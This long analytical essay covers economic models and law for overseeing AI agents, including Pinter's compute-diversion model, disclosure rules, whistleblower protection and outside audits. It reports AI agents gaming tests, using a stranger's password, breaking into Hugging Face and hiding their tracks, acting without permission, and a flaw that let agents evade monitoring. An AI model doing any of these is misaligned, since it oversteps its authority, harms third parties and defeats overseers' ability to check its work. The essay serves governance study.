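Many of a developer's decisions also have no price because they happen inside a company. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Within a firm, a worker moves from one department to another "because he is ordered to", not because the pay is better there. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and buyers often don't know in advance exactly what they will want. It can be cheaper to sign one contract in which a worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

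Market prices still put pressure on the firm as a whole, because a developer pays them for chips, power and staff and will lose money if it organises these badly. But a loss doesn't show which decision caused it. For the release decision in the first section, an outsider could use the rental price of computing capacity to estimate roughly what another month of testing would cost in hardware, but not the lost sales or the chance of an incident.

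Coase also noticed that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same transaction inside a firm. A sales tax falls on what a company buys but not on what it makes for itself, so it gives companies a reason to grow. A safety rule that applies only when a developer sells access to a model would similarly give the developer a reason to keep the model to itself and sell software written with it.

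### An agent that divides its computing capacity

In Coase's account of the firm, an employer directs people who mostly do as they are told within the limits of the contract, but an AI agent may use the company's resources for something other than its assigned task. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices could prevent this. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views.

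In the basic version of his model, many small, identical firms each own computing capacity A and hand it to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and the rest, b, into an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software the owner wants. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity. The owner then hires workers from a labour force of fixed size. Finally, a disaster may destroy part of every firm's output, and it is more likely when agents across the economy divert more capacity.

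The agent maximises the profit its firm can expect to keep, plus a score from the unauthorised task. If it diverts anything, its best choice satisfies this first-order condition:

m(X) × Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit. Π_a is the extra profit from another unit of useful capacity, before any disaster. X is total diversion across all firms, and m(X) is the share of profit owners can expect to keep at that level of diversion. If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income, then m = 1 − q + ρq. Here q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ determines how fast the probability rises with diversion.

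The right side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit. ψ is the weight of the score in the agent's objective, and b₀ determines how quickly the gain shrinks as the agent diverts more. If the gain from even the first unit is smaller than the expected profit it costs, the agent diverts nothing, although its objective still differs from the owner's.

If all the agents divert more, useful AI becomes scarcer. Firms then want fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. The scarcity and the lower wages both make the remaining useful capacity more profitable, so Π_a rises and the agents would give up more by diverting further. Pinter calls this price discipline.

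The shared risk works against this restraint. More diversion makes the disaster more likely, which lowers m. The disaster destroys profits but not the agent's score, since a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm's income collapses later. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to pursuing the score. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the score by the same proportion as profits.

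The balance between the two effects changes with the amount of diversion, so the same economy can settle at different levels. In Pinter's example, A is 1, ψ is 0.023, b₀ is 0.1, ξ is 5, and a disaster leaves only 1 per cent of income. There are three equilibria, meaning levels of diversion that the agents will choose if they expect them. Solving his equations at each gives these values:

| | Low | Middle | High |
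|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of the disaster, q | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit that owners expect to keep, m | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Profit from another useful unit, Π_a | 0.205 | 0.284 | 1.05 |
| The same, allowing for the disaster, m × Π_a | 0.176 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

If the agents expect little diversion, useful work is worthwhile and they divert 3 per cent. If they expect a lot, the firm will probably lose its profits anyway, so they divert 87 per cent, even though Π_a is five times as high. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If expectations start slightly above or below it and agents keep revising them to match the latest result, diversion moves to the high or the low level. Pinter notes that his model doesn't explain how a real economy would adjust. In this example, the low equilibrium disappears if ψ rises by about a fifth, leaving only the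 high one.

Market prices account for only a small part of the restraint. In the high equilibrium, Π_a, a firm's gain from one more unit of useful AI, is about five times what it would be with no diversion. If wages had not changed, it would still be about four times as high, because a firm with little useful AI left gains more from each unit. Wages also fall only if agents across the whole economy divert capacity, so a single small firm's agent can't count on this effect. However, many firms may rely on agents from the same provider. Pinter finds that a controller directing many firms' agents could have more or less reason to divert overall. Lower wages save its clients money, which favors diverting more, but its clients also share the risk, which favors diverting less.

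A more serious limitation is that prices affect the agent only because profit is part of its objective. Pinter suggests that an agent might value the firm's business because revenue pays for its computing. But if a developer trains a coding agent only to finish tasks, a change in wages won't affect what it does. The model also doesn't cover every kind of overreach. The agent that borrowed a password to repair a database was doing the job its user wanted, but in a way nobody had authorised. Giving it a stronger interest in profit could make it more willing to use the password.

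### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Owners also decide how much computing capacity to install. Each treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed, because one small firm can't change either. But when all firms expand together, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable, and the agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. This makes disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion.

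Pinter proves that firms in this one-sector economy install too much capacity, provided that agents already divert something and that the added risk from each extra unit diverted leads them to divert less than one more unit. In his example, firms install one unit of capacity, but welfare is highest at about 0.86 units. On the model's welfare scale, installing slightly more than one unit would subtract 0.200 per unit of added capacity, while the benefits to society would add only 0.141.

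With two sectors, the market can install too little AI in one of them. Suppose consumers want software and devices together. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price makes useful work more rewarding for software agents, which then divert less of their capacity from it. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent, and more AI in the device sector lowers total diversion and raises welfare. The result disappears if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other.

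In the example, a small charge on AI capacity in the software sector raises welfare, while a charge in the device sector lowers it. An equal charge on both achieves about three-quarters of the gain from charging software alone, and a small equal charge also raised welfare in all 27 variations Pinter tried. A uniform charge is therefore attractive to a regulator that can't tell the sectors apart, but Pinter warns that setting separate rates in practice would require precise data.

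### Spending on checks

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks right. In the model, verification lowers ψ. Pinter finds that more verification doesn't always help if capacity stays the same. When all firms check more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Owners don't anticipate this when they decide how much to spend on checks. Without a shared risk, society would gain from slightly less checking. When there is a shared risk, checks also make the disaster less likely, so more checking may raise or lower welfare.

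Moving money from capacity to checks works better. At the most profitable mix, the last dollar an owner spends on capacity adds as much useful work as the last dollar spent on checks. If all firms shift a few dollars from capacity to checks, useful work therefore stays about the same, and the agents divert less by about the amount that capacity falls. In Pinter's example, each firm has 1.196 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 0.443, leaving 0.753 units of useful work. If every firm raises its verification level from 0.812 to 0.822, each can give up about 0.0054 units of capacity and keep the same amount of useful work. Diversion falls by about 0.0054 units, and the disaster becomes less likely at no extra cost.

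The result applies to small shifts that all firms make together, starting from their most profitable mix. A single owner gains nothing by shifting alone, so an outside body might have to require the shift. That body could observe computing capacity fairly easily, but it would struggle to tell hard checks from easy ones, as it would with weeks of testing.

Pinter estimated plausible magnitudes by asking four language models, not by observing real agents. He asked Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to assess 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year, and collected three assessments from each model. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and that there is only one equilibrium.

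These are language models' opinions, not measurements. The low diversion was also largely an input. Nearly all the assessments included a figure for how much agents would divert without a shared risk, and the feedback from risk then added at most 0.13 percentage points. Two of the 36 further scenarios that the language models supplied had disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on how much agents actually divert. Developers hold most of the logs needed for such an estimate.

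### A market inside the AI system

If outside prices have little effect on an agent, its designers could try to create prices inside it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares today's training methods, in which developers correct bad outputs, to a city with police but no property rights. Chai would instead build the system from five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources by performing well. The designer decides which modules support or restrain one another, and the strength of these links changes with experience.

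If such a system makes up a plausible answer, the knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules that produced the answer lose resources in later rounds. Over time, modules should lose more resources by inventing answers than by working them out. Chai uses Coase's argument to decide how many modules to have, since competition among too few reveals little about what each one contributes, while a system with too many uses its computing power to run the competition.

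The scheme would produce records that an overseer could use, and Chai suggests watching how resources move between modules and treating a collapse in the rules module's share as a warning. But the usefulness of internal prices depends on what the designer asked the system to maximise. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) explains this with a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. A planner wants to maximise the value of what consumers buy, but some goods, such as engines that go straight into cars, have no consumer price. Kantorovich showed that a plan cannot be improved by any small change if and only if these goods can be given "shadow prices" at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Central planning and competition between profit-seeking units then lead to the same result, and the shadow prices follow from the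 planner's objective.

Suppose a company values a finished task at $10, each task takes two hours of computing, and nothing else is scarce. The shadow price of an hour is then $5. A safety check takes one hour and prevents $8 of harm to strangers. If the company's objective excludes this harm, the check costs $5 and earns nothing, so the internal market eliminates it. If the objective includes the harm, the check earns $8 and displaces some tasks. Competition puts each hour to its best use under either objective, but someone has to include harm to strangers in the objective first.

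Chai's example works because a false answer damages the system's own knowledge. Using a stranger's password finishes the job without damaging any of the modules, so the modules responsible might gain resources. The rules module could penalise this, but only if the designer had written a suitable rule and made it strong enough. Even then, rewarding finished tasks could weaken the rule during training, since Chai reports that tasks which call mainly for exploration shift the links toward exploration.

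Chai concedes that the designer must still choose the values, that people must monitor the system permanently, and that the modules may settle on bland answers that carry little risk for any of them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its scheme also relies on the modules competing, but they may cooperate instead, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Norms that fill the gaps

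*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) assumes that designers can rarely, if ever, write a complete objective. It compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, to a contract. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, the AI circled to hit targets and never finished the race.

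One example compares a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room with a worker paid for the same job. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would feel ashamed. Law and custom in effect add a term to her contract that forbids such damage.

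Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on outside norms in this way. The AI would need to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and treat expected condemnation as a reason against it. They prefer this to programming in a list of norms because the right action varies. If the boxes contain medical supplies for an emergency, for example, nobody may care about the vase.

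They also discuss selling the firm to the agent, an idea from economics in which the agent receives all the profit from its work and so has a reason to do it well. For an AI that tags photographs, this could mean a reward that also reflects advertising revenue and bad publicity. In Pinter's model, such a reward would make profit count for more and the score for less. But the agent would then be as indifferent as the owner to any harm that never affects profit, though outside norms can cover that harm.

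Norms can also spare an overseer some work. To apply a rule against entering other people's computer systems without permission, an overseer doesn't need to know the developer's training methods or the cost of a delay. Prices similarly reduce what people need to know, but the rule also applies where nobody pays for the damage.

The difficulty is getting an AI agent to act on the norm. Language models have improved greatly since 2018 and can usually explain why using a stranger's password is wrong. But when OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, the model continued tasks without asking for permission. The worker in the example has a job to lose and feels shame, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that it seems hard to carry outside penalties over to AI. The developer has to build the penalty into training, and may not want to make it very high in case the model gives up too easily. An outside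 body can decide what the norm should be, but it has to find out from the developer how strongly training enforces the norm and how often the model breaks it.

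## Duties to register and report, and protection for employees who speak

An outside body may not need a law to learn how often a model breaks a norm, because a developer can have its own reasons to publish the figure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose every developer has measured how often its agent oversteps its authority, and can publish the result or withhold it, but can't lie about it. Each developer's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average of 5 per cent, so any developer with a lower rate would gain by publishing. Buyers would then conclude that the silent developers had rates between 5 and 10 per cent, and would assume 7.5. A developer with a rate of 6 per cent would now want to publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible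 rate has nothing to gain by publishing.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a result. If half of all developers have never run the test, buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or none. In the example, developers that have run the test then stay silent if their rate is above about 5.9 per cent, the rate buyers assume when they hear nothing. About four in ten of the developers with results therefore stay silent. Even if nine in ten developers have run the test, those that find rates above 7.6 per cent still stay silent.

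Outsiders rarely know which tests a frontier developer has run, so when it publishes no result for a test, they can't tell whether it withheld the result or never ran the test. A rule that made developers list their tests, even without the results, would let outsiders tell the difference. But it wouldn't make developers run any tests, and one that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test.

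Publishing can also give away trade secrets. In the earlier case, where every developer has run the test, suppose that each percentage point in buyers' estimate costs a developer $10 million in sales. To convince buyers, the developer has to publish details of the model and the test, and so gives rivals know-how worth $20 million. Developers with rates above 6 per cent then stay silent, and buyers assume that the silent developers' rates average 8 per cent. If the know-how is worth $50 million, nobody gains by publishing, not even a developer whose agent never oversteps. Developers guard some details closely. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, but still tells its staff not to share model architectures.

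Buyers must also care about the answer. They have reason to ask about faults that would hurt them, but less reason to ask whether an agent breaks into other people's databases. A model kept inside the company has no buyers to ask about either.

Developers disclose much less than Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team of academic researchers, scores companies on how much they reveal about their main models. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the largest American developers scored in the middle. The fall partly reflects new questions and newly included companies, and the index measures openness, not safety. Still, if buyers punished silence as the theory assumes, few companies would score as low as 40.

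### What the laws require

California was the first American state to require frontier developers to disclose information by law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. The most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

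A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

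The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

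Other information goes in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

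California's law supports Grossman and Milgrom's assumption that disclosures are truthful. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the enacted text of the law, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue. In the release decision from the first section, the company was $30 million better off not waiting, so a single fine would not have changed its decision. Large developers also write the frameworks that the state can punish them for breaching, which gives them a reason to promise little.

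New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing threshold, and AI Law Wiki gives the same revenue threshold of $500 million. But developers have less time to report a critical safety incident. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* puts the deadline at 72 hours and names the state's Department of Financial Services as the recipient.

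The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a July 2025 Code of Practice explains how signatories can comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that signatories must write a general safety framework and, when they put a model on the market, a detailed report with evaluation results. They must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

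| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fullest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Registration | None | Developer files a disclosure statement before developing a model | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
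| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | General framework; detailed report tied to market release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Two to 15 days |

A short deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights if death or injury results, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent attacked another company's computers and did $100 million of damage but hurt nobody, the developer would have to report the attack only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.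 According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's attacks, so the Hugging Face break-in might qualify, though OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

The reports also reach few people. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only an anonymised yearly overview of incidents. The exemption protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but it also prevents buyers from reacting to the information, so any pressure on the developer has to come from the state. The Office must review the incident reports, but the law gives it no power to stop a release.

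### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can learn about a released model without the developer's help, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals compare it with their own. They get no such evidence about a model used only inside the company, which can be more dangerous than a public version. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. Such a model may also be able to change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

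All three sets of rules cover internal use only partly. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. The developer must describe in its framework how it reviews the safeguards on models it uses "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. A model can start as an experiment for five researchers and end up writing much of the company's code, with no clear point at which its use became extensive.

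In the EU, the detailed report is due when a model goes on the market, so Kwon and Casper argue that, for internal models, the authorities mainly see the general framework. The AI Act may reach further, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models within the Act. The detailed report would then seem to be due for those models too, but this reading is still untested.

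Internal models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed. The company decides which changes are material, so it can call each one minor even if together they matter a great deal. The next summary may mention the changes, but the American laws require only summaries, and neither law gives the regulator a way to check a summary against the underlying test results.

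A regulator faces a further obstacle when it doesn't know that a model exists. Normally it first establishes that an activity is within its authority, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied and enforces the rules. With an internal model, its authority depends on facts such as how much computing power the company used and what the model does, which the regulator may be unable to demand until it has established its authority. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore break its duty to cooperate for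 years, and the department might never find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Regulators know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, but they are much less likely to know which models these companies have built since their last releases. A company with large funds and no products would be harder to identify, and the revenue threshold would exempt it from the fullest duties. If it raised $5 billion, trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research, it would not be a large frontier developer under California or New York law. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

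### What registration adds

Registration requires a developer to come forward before a regulator asks. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Because the duty starts with development, a company can't avoid it by not releasing its model. To prove a breach, the regulator needs to show that a large developer is working on a frontier model in New York without a current statement, not that the model is dangerous.

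The New York statement mainly gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. Kwon and Casper point out that it doesn't reveal what internal models the company runs or how capable they are. Notifications to the European Commission under the AI Act are more informative because they concern individual models. Whether the duty to notify covers models that never reach the market depends on how far the Act extends to internal use.

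*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a fuller registry that Hadfield proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each advanced model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran, and what they know about its abilities and risks. The registry would not require them to meet any safety standard. Hadfield compares it to the registration of cars, pesticides and medical devices, and argues that a government can't regulate models it doesn't know about. The list of tests would also help with the problem in the disclosure example, because the government would know when a developer had results it could ask for.

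Hadfield would make buyers check the registration too, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work. A developer that failed to register would lose customers, and the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. This works well against foreign developers that want to sell in the country. It does little about models that aren't sold, since the proposal applies to developers that seek to deploy a model. For purely internal models, the authorities would have to rely on other outside signs, such as very large purchases of chips or electricity, and even those wouldn't show what the company was using the chips or electricity for.

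An official who knows whom to ask and has the power to ask may still not get full answers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents, under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

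No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI gives a different account. Its spokesperson said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. The complaint does rely on OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has more time to report what they do.

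### What employees may tell, and to whom

Employees can fill some of these gaps. They may know about an unregistered model or a fault that the company's summary leaves out, but they have usually promised to keep the company's information secret. Hadfield writes that the only people who might know the answers to some questions about AI risks are bound by such promises to AI companies.

California's law overrides such promises in a limited range of cases. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's reporting rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law does not list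 journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

Suppose an engineer on the safety team saw the agent use somebody else's password, and a colleague in sales knows that a hospital plans to give the agent wide access to its records. The company decides to release the agent on schedule, which breaks no law. The engineer can safely report this to the attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe that it creates a catastrophic risk, perhaps because the agent could disrupt the care of more than 50 patients. If she expects $800 million of damage and no injuries, this law doesn't protect her, however careless the decision was. It doesn't protect her colleague in either case, because assessing such risks isn't his job. An older California law lets any employee report a suspected violation of the law, but there is no violation here. The state could therefore never learn about the hospital's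 plans, even if the engineer reports the password incident.

The engineer may also not know how serious the fault is, since that depends on what her colleague knows. She can reduce her own risk by using the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company has to update her each month on its investigation and report to its officers and directors at least every quarter. The channel helps if management was unaware of the problem. If management already knows and has decided to go ahead, the channel brings the matter back to the people who made that decision, although it may also reach directors who had not heard of it.

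If the developer punishes an employee for reporting, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would deter others from speaking. These are strong protections for the people they cover. However, Kwon and Casper point out that employees must first recognise a problem and understand that it matters to a regulator, and that they still risk their careers. The RAISE Act has no comparable provisions.

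### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the dispute began with worries about models that reason without writing their steps down. Developers read written steps to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's researchers had used them to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni and others had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see.

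On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. The company opened a leak investigation. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of being the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies giving the publication any confidential information.

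Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. METR had investigated the break-in with Greenblatt's help, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. All three deny passing on confidential information.

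Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using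 it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published the details.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public record. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks about its model designs, which could be very valuable to rivals, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same explanation. OpenAI has had such a dispute before. In 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

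California's law would probably not protect the conversations with METR and Redwood Research, because neither is a listed recipient. It might protect the researchers' warnings inside OpenAI. If Korbak could show that his warnings to his superiors had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. But he would first have to convince a court that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. That may be difficult when the concern is how companies might design future models, even if it is well founded.

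The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from outside evaluation, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Later in October, the Journal reported that OpenAI had run a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

The effect on the remaining staff is harder to judge. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC (2026) that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Korbak told the Journal much the same and asked for clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors. Both men are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But whichever side is right about the dismissals, an employee who doesn't know which conversations could get her fired has good reason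 to avoid them all. An evaluator who hears nothing from her can't tell whether she has nothing to report or is afraid to speak.

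## Auditors and evaluators working inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company depends less on what employees dare to tell her, because she can read some of the logs herself. Outside testers have usually had much less information. The developer gives them a nearly finished model, and they run their own tests and report how it behaved.

To test the agent that borrowed a password, for example, a tester could set up a broken database, leave the password to a second one in a file, and count how often the agent uses it. She can't tell from the model alone whether training rewarded the shortcut, whether the developer had already seen it and dropped the test that exposed it, or whether a version with fewer restrictions is running inside the company. An auditor can investigate all three using non-public evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*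 that auditors should examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They call it an abstraction error to conclude that a company is safe because one part of it looks safe when tested alone.

Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, agreed in November 2026 to check four claims at OpenAI: that training didn't reward models for working against their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A tester with only the finished model can try to provoke the behaviour, but would need training records to find out what the training rewarded, and logs of internal use to find out whether a model has already attempted it.

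Inside access has also exposed faults in systems other than the models themselves. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026, as part of a trial, to attack the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a trick that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Testing how a model behaves would not have revealed the flaw in the monitoring. In March, METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, which also found several new weaknesses.

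### Levels of access and assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what a developer can give outside evaluators into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it, so the paper proposes three levels of access.

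| Level | What the evaluator gets | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access: she queries the model and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Minimal information | That a fault or dangerous ability exists, if a test brings it out | Whether a clean result means a safe model or a weak test |
| AL2 | Grey-box access: some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. Substantial information | Better estimates of what the model does, from tests aimed at likely weak points | What further training might bring out |
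| AL3 | White-box access: all the internals, and permission to train the model further. Comprehensive information | The most accurate picture of what the model can do | How the company uses the model and decides on its release |

Suppose an agent finds a stranger's password during a task and uses it in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator with black-box access who runs the task 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing this happen. She needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, she may be able to stop the agent when it finds the password and read the probabilities of its possible next steps, which would let her detect a rare choice without thousands of runs. With white-box access, she can also train the model a little further to find out whether it fails at a dangerous task because it can't do it or because it has learned to refuse.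 If she can read the company's logs of 50,000 similar tasks from real use, she can expect to find about 50 real cases.

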